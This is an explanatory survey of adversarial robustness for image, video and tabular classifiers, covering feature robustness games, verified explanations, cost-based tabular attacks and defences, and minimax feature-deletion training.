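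For the competitive game, the program divided a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship into ten features, numbered from the most to the least sensitive. The upper bound on feature robustness (FR) was 2.38 after one iteration, set by feature 4. It fell to 1.94 after two, set by feature 8, and to 1.75 after three, set by feature 9. The program had found an adversarial example inside every feature, so all ten are fragile against a player allowed perturbations of size up to 1.75. Changing a single value was enough to produce an adversarial example in features 1, 2 and 3.

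The lower bound for the ship was 0.48, so at least one feature withstands changes of that size. In the same passage, however, the lower bound for feature 4 alone rises from 0.42 to 0.56. If that is correct, the bound for the whole image should be at least 0.56. The ship's upper bound is less than four times its lower bound, a much smaller ratio than for the digit. This may be partly because each search covers only the dimensions of one feature.

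On a "speed limit 70" sign, the feature-selecting player won. The program found adversarial examples in features 1 to 5 by changing a single pixel, but for at least one feature it found none within the search limit. Wu and colleagues conclude that at least one feature is robust, and they credit Monte Carlo tree search with finding it. But random play can miss adversarial examples, so establishing robustness would require a systematic search of the whole feature or a certificate from the Lipschitz constants.

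An iteration took seconds to minutes for small features and up to hours for large ones. In the cooperative game, each iteration of Monte Carlo tree search typically took minutes, while iterations of A* took minutes at first and hours as the tree expanded. To test the effect of size directly, Wu and colleagues let between two and ten features of the digit "4" change, and allowed 10 iterations of Monte Carlo tree search and 1,000 of A* each time. The gap between the bounds widened as more dimensions could change.

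DeepGame does much better when it only has to find adversarial examples. Here Wu and colleagues used the cooperative game with an inflated A* estimate, which is faster but no longer gives a lower bound. They compared it with five other programs on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, counting the pixels changed. The table gives averages for three of the programs.

| Program | Pixels changed, MNIST | Seconds, MNIST | Pixels changed, CIFAR-10 | Seconds, CIFAR-10 |
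|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| CW | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |

They also attacked a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard-camera pictures. Changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values altered its answer. They then took the 500 pictures that it had not classified as green and made it classify every one as green. These results put a worryingly low upper bound on the tampering needed to change the network's answer, but there is no lower bound to show how much it would withstand.

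### The partition changes the answer

Wu and colleagues show images partitioned by SIFT keypoints, by sensitivity (also called saliency), and by superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. They display the partitions side by side but don't compute FR for the same image under each.

In an invented example, changing how inputs are grouped into features changes FR by a factor of five. A classifier has four inputs, all starting at 0, and its class changes when a score rises by 1. The score rises by 5 for each unit of change in the first two inputs and by 1 for each unit in the last two. Distances are measured in L1. If we group the inputs by sensitivity, the sensitive pair has a radius of 0.2 and the insensitive pair a radius of 1, so FR is 1. If each feature instead contains one sensitive and one insensitive input, both radii are 0.2 and FR is 0.2. The maximum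 safe radius is 0.2 in both cases.

A saliency partition tends to give a high FR because it groups the least sensitive pixels together, and FR is the radius of the most robust feature. The ship's final upper bound came from feature 9 of 10, which fits this pattern. Saliency also depends on the network, so two networks get different partitions of the same photograph and their FR values measure different things. SIFT and superpixels avoid this problem because they use only the image.

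The partition cannot change the true value of the cooperative game, but it may affect how quickly a program finds a good adversarial example. On MNIST, the older tool by Wicker and colleagues, which used SIFT features, changed an average of 27.96 pixels, while DeepGame with a saliency partition changed 6.11. The two programs also search in different ways, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the partition.

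### The same method on videos

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) adapts the cooperative game to networks that recognise human actions. One player picks an optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture appears to move from one frame to the next, and the other player alters that flow in small steps. The paper's formula for the step size uses only the margin at the original video. This is much easier to satisfy than a condition at every grid point, but it doesn't cover grid points closer to the boundary, where the margin is smaller.

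For a video of a hammer throw, 20 iterations of a search that follows the network's gradients gave an upper bound of 5670.31, and 1,000 iterations of A* gave a lower bound of 52.95. Wu's thesis adds a video of floor gymnastics, with an upper bound of 2100.45 and a lower bound of 146.61. These are distances between flows, so their sizes can't be compared with those of distances between photographs, but we can compare how far apart the bounds stayed.

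| Input | Game | Upper bound (L2) | Lower bound (L2) | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten "4" | cooperative | 2.84 | 0.012 | 237 |
| Ship | competitive | 1.75 | 0.48 | 3.6 |
| Hammer throw | cooperative | 5670.31 | 52.95 | 107 |
| Floor gymnastics | cooperative | 2100.45 | 146.61 | 14 |

Computing the gradients took about 30 minutes for each frame. After that, each iteration took minutes at first, but improving the lower bound could take hours once the tree had grown.

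### Which pixels may change?

DeepGame starts from given features and looks for a distance, while later researchers started from a distance ε and looked for the features. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) divides the pixels of an image into an explanation and a set of irrelevant pixels. As long as the pixels in the explanation keep their values, no change of up to ε in the irrelevant pixels can alter the network's decision. An explanation that contains every pixel trivially meets this definition, but according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), most researchers regard smaller explanations as more informative.

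VeriX uses a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that a network's decision is the same for every input in a region or to find an input where it differs. VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time. For each pixel, the verifier checks the region in which this pixel and all those already found irrelevant may change together by up to ε. If the decision never changes, VeriX adds the pixel to the irrelevant set. Otherwise, it adds the pixel to the explanation and keeps it fixed from then on.

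Wu, Wu and Barrett illustrate this with nine pixels. The first three pass the check. When pixel 4 is allowed to change along with them, the verifier finds an input with a different class, so pixel 4 goes into the explanation. The same happens with pixels 5 and 8, while pixels 6, 7 and 9 are irrelevant. Each pixel in the explanation comes with an altered image that shows why it is needed. On real digits, the explanations can include background pixels as well as the pen strokes. For a "2", for example, some dark pixels have to stay dark so that the network does not classify the digit as a "0" or a "3".

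This solves a problem that FR leaves open. The irrelevant pixels are safe to change together, but two robust features may not be, like the words "free" and "pills" in the earlier spam example. However, the result depends on the order in which the method tests features. If it tests "free" first, deleting that word alone changes nothing, so "free" is irrelevant and "pills" becomes the explanation. If it tests "pills" first, "free" becomes the explanation. Both explanations are minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed from them. Finding the smallest minimal explanation usually takes too much computation for large images, so VeriX starts with the pixels to which the network is least sensitive to try to get a small one.

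### What verifiers can handle now

Most current verifiers analyze the network's internal computations instead of checking a grid of inputs. In most of these studies, the network consists of weighted sums followed by ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. The verifier first computes a conservative lower bound on the winning class's lead over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the decision is safe. If not, the verifier picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the ReLU's input is negative or positive. Each case is simpler and gives a tighter bound. The verifier keeps splitting until every case is safe or it finds an adversarial example. At worst, the number of cases doubles with every ReLU.

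In 2018, Wu and colleagues reported that one early verifier of this general kind could handle networks with up to 300 ReLUs. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) worked with a network for MNIST digits that has about 230,000 ReLUs. That network came from research on training networks to be easy to certify, so an ordinary network of the same size may be harder to certify.

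At this size the verifier often runs out of time, and the standard method then adds the pixel to the explanation to be safe. For one MNIST digit, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.25, the resulting explanation covered a large part of the image and was of little use. The new method instead labels such pixels "unknown" and lets them vary in all later checks. In a small example with nine medical measurements, the standard method puts measurements 6, 7 and 9 in the explanation, although the verifier had timed out on 7 and 9. With the new method, 7 is unknown, and the verifier finds inputs that change the decision for 6, 8 and 9. The standard method had left 8 out only because it held 7 fixed.

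De Palma and colleagues' program, FaVeX, also saves time by testing features in batches and reusing work from earlier checks. They say provably minimal explanations had been hard to compute except for networks with tens of ReLUs or low-dimensional inputs. They report useful explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but these explanations allow for unknown pixels and are minimal only relative to what the verifier can settle in the time allowed.

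*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a different method to handle larger networks. It replaces the network with a smaller, simplified one, such that any explanation valid for the small network is also valid for the original. An explanation found for the small network may contain more features than the original requires, so the method restores detail to the network step by step, removing features from the explanation until it is minimal for the original as well.

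Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. The 2025 round had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, and eight teams ran their tools on hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

A verifier could also compute FR without a game tree, if FR means the largest per-feature radius. For the feature "Grass", it would let only that feature's pixels change, each by up to ε, and check whether the decision can change. Each check would halve the range of possible ε, so ten checks would narrow the L-infinity radius from between 0 and 1 to within about 0.001. An image with ten features would need 100 checks, fewer than the 784 that VeriX needs for an MNIST digit. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier method that finds the maximum safe radius by the same kind of repeated halving. If the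 verifier ran out of time, we would know only that the radius lies between the largest ε proved safe and the smallest ε known to produce an adversarial example.

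## How does feature robustness differ from norm-bounded robustness?

The feature robustness value (FR), taken as the largest per-feature radius, uses the same distance measure as norm-bounded robustness. The two properties differ in which dimensions may change together and in who chooses those dimensions.

| | Norm-bounded robustness | Feature robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | all input dimensions together | the dimensions of one feature |
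| How we measure change | one norm over all dimensions | the same norm, within the feature |
| Who chooses | the perturbing player alone | an opponent names the feature and the perturbing player changes it |
| What a radius above ε establishes | no input within ε has another class | at least one feature withstands every change up to ε while the others stay fixed |

Norm-bounded robustness is the stronger property, since FR is never smaller than the maximum safe radius. A classifier can have a high FR without norm-bounded robustness, like the earlier spam filter, which a spammer can beat only by deleting both "free" and "pills".

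### One loan application

Suppose a bank's classifier uses three fields of a loan form and rejects an applicant who earns $40,000, is 30 years old and has five open accounts. The bank rescales each field to run from 0 to 1, with income from $0 to $200,000, age from 18 to 98 and accounts from 0 to 10. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 lets every field change by up to a tenth of its range, which is $20,000 for income, 8 years for age and one account.

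The ball contains the same applicant at age 38, even though the applicant cannot age eight years before the decision and the bank checks ages against passports. It excludes a version of the applicant with three accounts instead of five, although closing two accounts may take only a couple of phone calls.

These mistakes can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Under both rules below, the applicant is 7 points short of approval and gains points in proportion to the change in each field.

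| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Points for $20,000 more income | 1 | 1 |
| Points for 8 more years of age | 1 | 6 |
| Points for one account fewer | 4 | 1 |
| Most points available inside the ball | 6 | 8 |
| Points for closing two accounts | 8 | 2 |

Rule A passes a robustness test at radius 0.1 and rule B fails it. Yet the applicant can get past rule A by closing two accounts. Under rule B, an applicant who can't change their age would still need another $40,000 of income even after closing all five accounts.

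If each field is a feature, FR puts the rules in the right order, but partly by luck. Getting past rule A takes $140,000 more income, 56 more years or two fewer accounts. The first two are changes of 0.7 and the third is a change of only 0.2, but FR is the largest of the three, 0.7, so it ignores the easiest way past the rule. Under rule B, closing every account still isn't enough, so FR exceeds any search limit.

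A more useful number for the bank is the radius when income and accounts can change but age cannot, which is 0.2 under rule A and 0.4 under rule B. Neither definition gives this number directly, because no opponent chooses which fields can change here. The passport check prevents changes to age, but people can still close accounts.

### What rescaling can repair

A defender of norm balls could reply that the bank chose bad scales. Suppose the bank instead limits changes to $20,000 for income, zero years for age and three for the number of accounts. Age is now fixed, and for the other two fields we can divide the size of each change by its limit and take the larger result. This is a weighted L-infinity norm, and its unit ball allows the applicant to close two accounts but not to grow older, which resolves both of the original complaints.

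FR depends just as much on sensible scales. If the bank measured the number of accounts on a scale from 0 to 50, closing two accounts would count as a change of 0.04 instead of 0.2, and the feature would look five times as fragile.

Norms can also handle features that contain several dimensions. A group norm measures the change within each feature, for example by L2, and then combines the results. Taking the largest result allows every feature to change by up to ε at the same time, while adding the results limits the total change across all features to ε.

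Some feature models have no equivalent norm, however. In one such model, the perturbing player may change any single feature. With two features, the permitted changes form a cross with one arm along each axis. The ball of a norm is always convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A line from the end of one arm to the end of the other leaves the cross, so the cross isn't the ball of any norm.

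The smallest convex shape around the cross is a diamond, which is the L1 ball. If no field reaches the end of its range, a classifier that adds up points is robust on the cross exactly when it is robust on the diamond, because the highest total in the diamond is always at a corner, and the corners are also in the cross. The range matters for the spam filter that blocks "free" or "pills", since a spammer can delete each word only once. With a budget of two deletions, the spammer can delete only one of the words within the cross, so the email is still blocked, but can delete both within the diamond and get it through.

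Another difference that rescaling can't remove is that a norm assigns the same size to a change and its reverse, even though an applicant can easily earn less and may be unable to earn more. Wu and colleagues list symmetry among the properties a distance must have, and say their results hold for any distance with those properties.

### From distances to prices

Researchers studying tabular data, such as loan forms and transaction records, have tried to replace the plain norm with measures closer to an attacker's real constraints. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider a loan applicant who lies on the form and wants an expert not to notice. In their example, the applicant would lie about the number of pets instead of the salary.

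They give each field a weight v that stands for how closely an expert would check it, and use the strength of the field's correlation with the outcome as an estimate. For a change r, the applicant solves this problem:

minimise ‖r × v‖, field by field, such that x + r gets the loan and x + r is coherent.

Coherence rules out absurd values such as negative ages. Apart from this condition, the method measures changes with an ordinary norm on rescaled fields.

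Ballet and colleagues tested their attack, LowProFool, on four sets of credit data: German Credit, Australian Credit, Default Credit Card and Lending Club Loan. They treated whole-number fields as continuous and dropped categorical fields with no natural order. The attack succeeded almost 95% of the time on three datasets and 86% on the fourth. They compared it with DeepFool, an attack from image research that looks for a small change that moves an input across the decision boundary. LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's by the plain L2 norm. By the weighted norm they were smaller, and on the Default Credit Card data they were 60% as large.

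They did not train a defence. Correlation is also a poor guide to what an applicant can change, because a field may correlate only weakly with repayment and still be impossible to falsify. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) adds that nobody had compared the rival measures of imperceptibility with each other or with human judgement, and uses plain L2 instead.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that imperceptibility is often the wrong concern. If a fraudster raises a transaction from $200 to $2,000 and the detector lets it through, it hardly matters that the change is large. They ask what the change costs. The permitted set contains every feasible input x′ whose total change cost is within a budget ε:

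c₁(x₁, x′₁) + c₂(x₂, x′₂) + … ≤ ε,

where each term is the price of moving one field from its old value to its new one. Raising a value may cost more than lowering it, and switching from an Android phone to an iPhone can have a price although no number measures the distance between them.

The prices are rough estimates, based partly on darknet markets. For card payments, changing the device type costs $0.10, a new email domain $0.20 and a different type of card $20. For home loans, changing the weekday of the application costs $0.10, each extra dollar of income $1, a new phone number $10, a temporary transfer of a car $100 and a fake diploma $1,000.

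The cost of raising a credit score, which has a maximum of 1, depends on the starting score. An applicant can pay someone with a top score to share their credit. Kireev and colleagues assume this costs $10,000 and halves the gap between the applicant's score and 1. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs as much as moving from 0.9 to 0.95. On a logarithmic scale of the remaining gap, equal steps cost the same, so rescaling removes this difference from norm-bounded robustness.

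At the card-payment prices, an attacker can change both the device type and the email domain for 30 cents, and the only other change costs $20. An attacker with $10 can therefore do no more than one with 30 cents. With a $10 budget, attacks on three kinds of unprotected model succeeded in 45% of cases on average, using changes worth at most 30 cents. A $30 budget pays for all three changes and raised the success rate to 57%.

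### What protection cost in accuracy

Kireev and colleagues then trained classifiers on inputs altered within the budget. Searching the permitted changes for every training example would have been too slow, so they replaced the permitted set with a larger, continuous one. This set is a weighted L1 ball, except that increases and decreases can have different weights, so the defence again uses a norm or something very close to one.

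The larger set contains inputs that no real transaction can have. For example, an attacker with a budget of $10 can't afford a new type of card, but the training procedure allows half of the change, so the classifier learns to resist a payment made half by one type of card and half by another. This makes the defence cautious, and the classifier may lose accuracy by resisting attacks that cannot happen.

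A simple alternative is to zero out every field that an attacker can change, during both training and use, so that the attacker has nothing left to manipulate. By ignoring a field, the bank takes the role of the feature-selecting player and prevents the applicant from exploiting that field. The table gives the accuracy of models with and without this masking.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy with all fields | Accuracy with changeable fields masked | Random guessing |
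|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot (over 3,400 accounts) | detect automated accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEECIS (about 600,000 transactions) | detect fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| HomeCredit (300,000 applicants) | predict repayment | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

A trained defence is useful only if it loses less accuracy than masking. Masking lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on TwitterBot, so Kireev and colleagues saw no room for improvement and trained no defence there. The drop is 7 points on IEEECIS and 12.4 on HomeCredit, where an attacker can manipulate 28 of the 33 fields.

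On both of these datasets, cost-based training worked as long as the attacker stayed within the budget the defender had assumed. But on IEEECIS, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that masking was the better choice, which implies a loss of roughly 7 points or more. This is unsurprising because $30 pays for every change the attacker can make, so the classifier can safely learn little from the fields the attacker can change.

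The defender also has to guess the attacker's budget. On HomeCredit, a model trained against a $10 budget gave little protection when the attacker could spend $1,000. Kireev and colleagues also studied attackers who compare the cost with the expected gain. Later work has mostly refined the attacks. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents an attack designed to change few fields by small amounts while satisfying rules that a program extracts from the data.

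### Numbers and categories together

Forms mix numbers with categories, and there is no obvious way to compare a change in one with a change in the other. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) use their tool, AURORA, which adds the Euclidean (L2) distance for the numerical fields to the number of positions that differ in the encoded categories. Replacing one category with another counts as 2, because one position switches off and another switches on.

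AURORA gives an adversarial example full weight up to a threshold distance and less weight beyond it, falling to a tenth at twice the threshold. The threshold is the sum of 2 for each categorical field and the absolute median of each numerical field. An attack that changes every categorical field to another valid value, and leaves the numerical fields unchanged, therefore still gets full weight. This is a lenient standard of realism, and it shows that a distance can account for field types without reflecting what an attacker can do.

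Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, set separate budgets for discrete and continuous changes, allowing at most d discrete changes together with a change of at most ε in L2 norm to the continuous values. They use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and counts the resulting labels as votes. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the underlying classifier.

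Suppose the noise on the numerical fields has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the classifier refuses a loan on 90% of the noisy copies. The standard formula then guarantees that refusal keeps its majority under any numerical change smaller than 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Suppose also that changing one category could reduce the share of refusals to 70%, which is still a majority. Neither kind of change overturns the refusal by itself. But starting from 70%, the formula only covers numerical changes smaller than 0.25 × 0.52 = 0.13, so a new category and a numerical change of 0.3 might together overturn it.

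Delattre and colleagues prove that separate certificates do not combine in general, and derive a formula for the joint worst case. They test it on text-and-image safety filters and on a tabular task. This kind of certificate is closer to a bank's actual problem than a single norm is, although it still treats all changes of category as equally easy unless the bank holds some fields fixed.

### Do norm-robust models resist other changes?

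Rule A shows that a classifier can pass a norm-bounded test and still fail on a change that is easy to make. How often this happens in trained models is an empirical question, and some of the best recent evidence comes from face recognition. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied semantic changes, which alter something meaningful such as a person's apparent age, pose or expression.

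Their attack, BoundStyle, uses a program that generates faces from a list of numbers. It changes the list slightly so that a recognition network no longer matches the new face to another photograph of the same person. Training the network against small pixel changes, limited by the L-infinity norm, changed its accuracy under this attack by only about one percentage point, up or down. The same training improved accuracy by up to 9.3 points against an older attack, DiffPrivate. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate also adds faint pixel noise to the face, so the results are consistent with norm-based training mainly protecting against noise.

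Training on semantic changes helped more. One network recognised 99.1% of unaltered pairs from a standard set of photographs. Under a BoundStyle attack of size 2, it recognised 70.8% before this training and 84.3% after it. At size 3, its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 50.7%. On a second set of photographs, though, training raised accuracy against attacks of size 3 only from 34.6% to 35.3%.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. The two test sets contained 372 pairs in total, and the finding about pixel training came from a side experiment. At size 3, people also became much worse at recognising the faces, so some of the network's failures may not count as mistakes.

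The size of a BoundStyle attack is also an L2 norm, measured on the list of numbers from which the face is generated. *SCOOTER* (2025) defines an unrestricted adversarial example partly by the absence of a norm limit on the input, but notes that some such methods still limit the norm in a learned representation. A small change in that representation can make a face look slightly older while changing thousands of pixels. Replacing pixels with better coordinates is a more radical form of rescaling, and it requires a program that generates realistic inputs.

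There seems to be no equally direct test for loan or fraud models. Kireev and colleagues compared their defences with unprotected and masked models, but not with a model trained to resist changes within an ordinary norm ball. Norm-robust tabular models can fail against cheap changes, but we don't know how often.

### Robust and non-robust features

The phrase "robust feature" has another, better-known meaning. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use "feature" for a function f that computes a number from an input. They scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, and label the two classes y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if

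the average of y × f(x) is at least ρ.

It is a robust feature if it remains useful after an opponent has altered every input in the most damaging way. Let Δ(x) be the set of changes that the opponent may make to x, which is typically a norm ball. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some positive γ, if

the average of the smallest y × f(x + δ), over all δ in Δ(x), is at least γ.

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some positive ρ but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

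For example, suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the label on 90% of images. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an opponent can reverse it on every image with a faint perturbation, its worst-case average is −1 and it is non-robust. A second feature agrees with the label on 80% of images, so its usefulness is 0.6. If the opponent can make it disagree with the label on only a further 10% of images, its worst-case average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and it is robust. The first feature is still more useful to a network trained only for accuracy.

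Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist because networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. In support, they showed that networks trained on datasets containing only non-robust features could still classify ordinary images well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such features are useful more broadly, since good features should also help a network learn general representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of trained weights rather than non-robust features.

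This kind of robustness is an average over a dataset, while FR concerns a single input. The features also differ. The region "Cat" may contain both a robust feature, such as the outline of the ears, and a non-robust one, such as a faint texture in the fur. The radius of "Cat" measures how much change the region withstands, whichever of these patterns the network relies on.

### Robustness inside the network

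In *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), Petzka and colleagues use "feature robustness" in yet another sense. Their features are the values φ(x) that a layer inside the network computes from an input x. They perturb these values directly by adding δAφ(x), where δ is a small number and A is a matrix that mixes the values. They then measure how much this raises the loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to minimise. This does not require finding an input that would produce the perturbed values.

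The next layer multiplies φ(x) by its weights w, and

w(φ(x) + δAφ(x)) = (w + δwA)φ(x).

Perturbing the features therefore has the same effect as perturbing the weights. If the loss is flat around the trained weights, meaning that it changes little when they move, it also changes little when the features do. Petzka and colleagues prove that, averaged over a family of matrices A that preserve length, the increase in loss is at most about

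δ²κ ÷ 2m,

where m is the number of values in φ(x) and κ is a measure called relative flatness, which is lower for a flatter loss. Doubling the perturbation thus roughly quadruples the limit. The result assumes that training has reached a local minimum of the loss and that the correct labels do not change under small perturbations of the features.

Petzka and colleagues use feature robustness to explain generalisation, which is how well a network performs on data it has not seen. According to *FAM* (2023), they divide the gap between performance on training data and on new data into two parts. One depends on how representative the training data are, and the other is feature robustness. If the data are representative, a network with high feature robustness in this sense should do well on new applications from the same population, but it could still approve an applicant who has just closed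 two accounts.

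## How is a classifier trained against the worst change of features?

A bank that expects applicants to close accounts before they apply can train its classifier to allow for this. Minimax training looks for the parameters with the smallest total loss after a perturbing player has changed each training example in the most damaging way allowed, whereas ordinary training uses the examples unchanged. The game is zero-sum because the perturbing player gains exactly what the classifier's builder loses. The builder chooses the parameters first, and the perturbing player replies knowing them.

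### The feature-deletion game

Globerson and Roweis work with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results, and predict class +1 if the total is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The margin of an example is this total multiplied by the example's label, so it is positive when the classifier is right. (In earlier sections the margin was a difference between two of a network's confidences.) The hinge loss is 1 minus the margin, or 0 if the margin is at least 1. A support vector machine, or SVM, is a standard linear classifier trained to minimise the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the squares of the weights.

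In the deletion game, the perturbing player sets K features of each example to zero and may choose different features for different examples. Deleting a feature removes its contribution to the margin, which is label × weight × feature value. The most damaging choice is therefore the K features with the largest contributions, which the player can find by sorting.

Take the input (1, 1, 1) with label +1, and let K = 1.

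| Weights | Margin | Margin after the worst deletion | Hinge loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0 |

Before the deletion, both sets of weights have a margin of 2.0 and no loss. Afterwards only the equal weights keep the margin above 1.

The builder's problem is to choose the weights w that minimise

½(w₁² + … + w_d²) + C × the sum over examples of [1 − m + s]₊,

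where m is an example's margin, s is the total contribution of its K largest contributors, and [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers with 0. The constant C determines how much the loss counts against the penalty on weights.

The term s is difficult to handle because it is the result of the other player's maximisation and changes with the weights. Writing one constraint for every possible deletion is impractical, since there are more than 10^79 ways to choose 50 pixels from a 784-pixel image. Globerson and Roweis instead use linear programming duality to replace the maximisation with a minimisation that has the same optimal value.

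Let c_j be the contribution of feature j and α_j the fraction of it that the player deletes. The fractions lie between 0 and 1 and add up to K. (Allowing fractions doesn't help the player, because deleting the top K features whole is still best.) Now take any number z, and any numbers v_j that are at least 0, such that z + v_j ≥ c_j for every feature. Then

α₁c₁ + … + α_dc_d ≤ Kz + v₁ + … + v_d,

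because the fractions add up to K and none is greater than 1. The right-hand side is an upper limit on the damage, and by duality the lowest such limit equals the damage. For the weights 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, we can choose z = 0.4 and v = (0.8, 0, 0). The limit is then 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is what the worst deletion removes.

The builder can now minimise over w, z and v together, with no maximisation left inside the problem. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves in polynomial time. It is much larger than the SVM's quadratic program because it needs a separate v for every feature of every example. A hundred images of 784 pixels require 78,400 v variables, while the SVM has fewer than 900 variables in total.

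The solution also contains a strategy for the perturbing player, in which deletions can be fractional. If (1, 1, 1) is the only training example and C is large enough, the best weight for each feature is 1/2 and the player deletes a third of each feature. This resembles the mixed strategies in the game between the spammer and the filter designer. A builder who knew that the player would always delete the first feature would move weight to the other two.

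A player who deletes different pixels from each image is too pessimistic a model of a camera's dead pixels, which are the same in every picture. Globerson and Roweis also consider a player who must delete the same features from every example. They found no efficient way to solve this version, and trying every possible set of K features is impractical for the values of K they needed, often around ten.

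### What happened when features disappeared

Globerson and Roweis compared their method, FDROP, with an SVM on twelve pairs of handwritten digits that were hard for an SVM to distinguish. They trained on 50 images of each digit and deleted up to 150 pixels from each test image. FDROP's error rate rose more slowly than the SVM's as more pixels were deleted.

They also trained on 50 emails at a time from two spam collections. On the public SpamBase data, which has 57 terms, FDROP made fewer errors than the other method even when no features were missing. On one author's own mail, with 185 terms, FDROP did better when up to 20 features were deleted. With more deletions, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

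These experiments deleted test features at random, so they don't measure how well minimax training handles the worst-case deletions it was designed for. When Globerson and Roweis deleted 50 random pixels from images of 4s and 7s, the best value of K was only 25. They chose K using separate images with the same number of deletions, so the method had some advance information about how many pixels would be deleted.

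In pictures of the worst deletions, with the 50 most damaging pixels removed, a "5" looks much like a "3" and a "9" much like a "7". A person might misread some of these digits too, so training a classifier to keep the original label may be a mistake.

### Why cap the largest weight?

*Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) allows some features to matter more than others by giving each one a value, which may stand for how informative the feature is or for the price of obtaining it, such as the cost of a medical test. The perturbing player can delete any set of features whose values add up to at most N. The remaining features are therefore always worth at least P, where P is the total value of all features minus N.

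For every training example and every set J of remaining features, the classifier must satisfy

margin using only J ≥ γ × (value of J) ÷ P − ξ.

Here γ is a chosen margin and ξ ≥ 0 is the example's shortfall. Training minimises the average shortfall while keeping every weight at most C in absolute value. The required margin is higher when the player deletes less. For example, if three features each have value 1 and N = 1, the required margin is γ when two features remain and 1.5γ when all three remain.

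This is a linear program, but it has a constraint for every possible J. Duality again gives a much smaller program, whose size is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. The two programs are equivalent if every feature has value 0 or 1 and N is a whole number. With other values, the smaller program also guards against a player who can delete part of one feature. If the inputs have length at most 1, this extra protection raises the minimum loss by at most C ÷ γ.

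The training examples have all their features, so a low training error doesn't by itself guarantee anything about inputs with features missing. Dekel and Shamir prove a bound on the share of future examples that the perturbing player can get misclassified. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, this share is at most

L + √(2Lβ ÷ (m − 1)) + 2β ÷ (m − 1).

L is the share of training examples that fall short of the required margin after some permitted deletion. β is ln(m/δ) plus the sum of ln(4PC ÷ γv_j) over all features, where v_j is the value of feature j. The proof assumes that feature values lie between −1 and 1 and that the classifier adds no constant to its total.

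Suppose, using invented numbers, that a spam filter has 57 features of value 1, with N = 7, C = 1, γ = 10, δ = 0.05 and L = 5%. With 4,000 training emails, the player can cause at most 21% of future emails to be misclassified. With 50 emails, the formula's limit is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee for training sets as small as those in the spam experiments.

Dekel and Shamir limit the largest weight because they want a dense classifier, one that spreads its weight over many features. The type of limit matters. For example, an input has feature values (2, 1, 1) and label +1, and the classifier needs a margin of 2. The table gives the weights that achieve this margin with the smallest penalty.

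| What the builder minimises | Weights | Margin after the worst single deletion |
|---|---|---|
| sum of the weights' sizes (L1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| square root of the sum of squares (L2) | 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 |
| largest weight (L-infinity) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

With an L1 penalty, all the weight goes to the strongest feature. If the penalty depends only on the largest weight, the builder can raise the weights of the two weaker features to the same level without increasing the penalty.

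Worst-case training doesn't always produce dense classifiers. In *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025), the opponent picks the data's probability distribution from those that fit estimated averages of the features. This game leads to an L1 penalty and a classifier that uses only some of the features. The opponent doesn't delete features, so there is less reason to keep spare ones.

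Dekel and Shamir tested their method on 1,000 artificial examples with 20 ordinary features. They reversed each label with probability 0.2, then added two features that were exact copies of the correct label. Neither their method nor an SVM made any errors when one copy was deleted. Deleting both raised the SVM's error to 47.7%, close to guessing, while their method's rose to 22%, just above the best possible rate.

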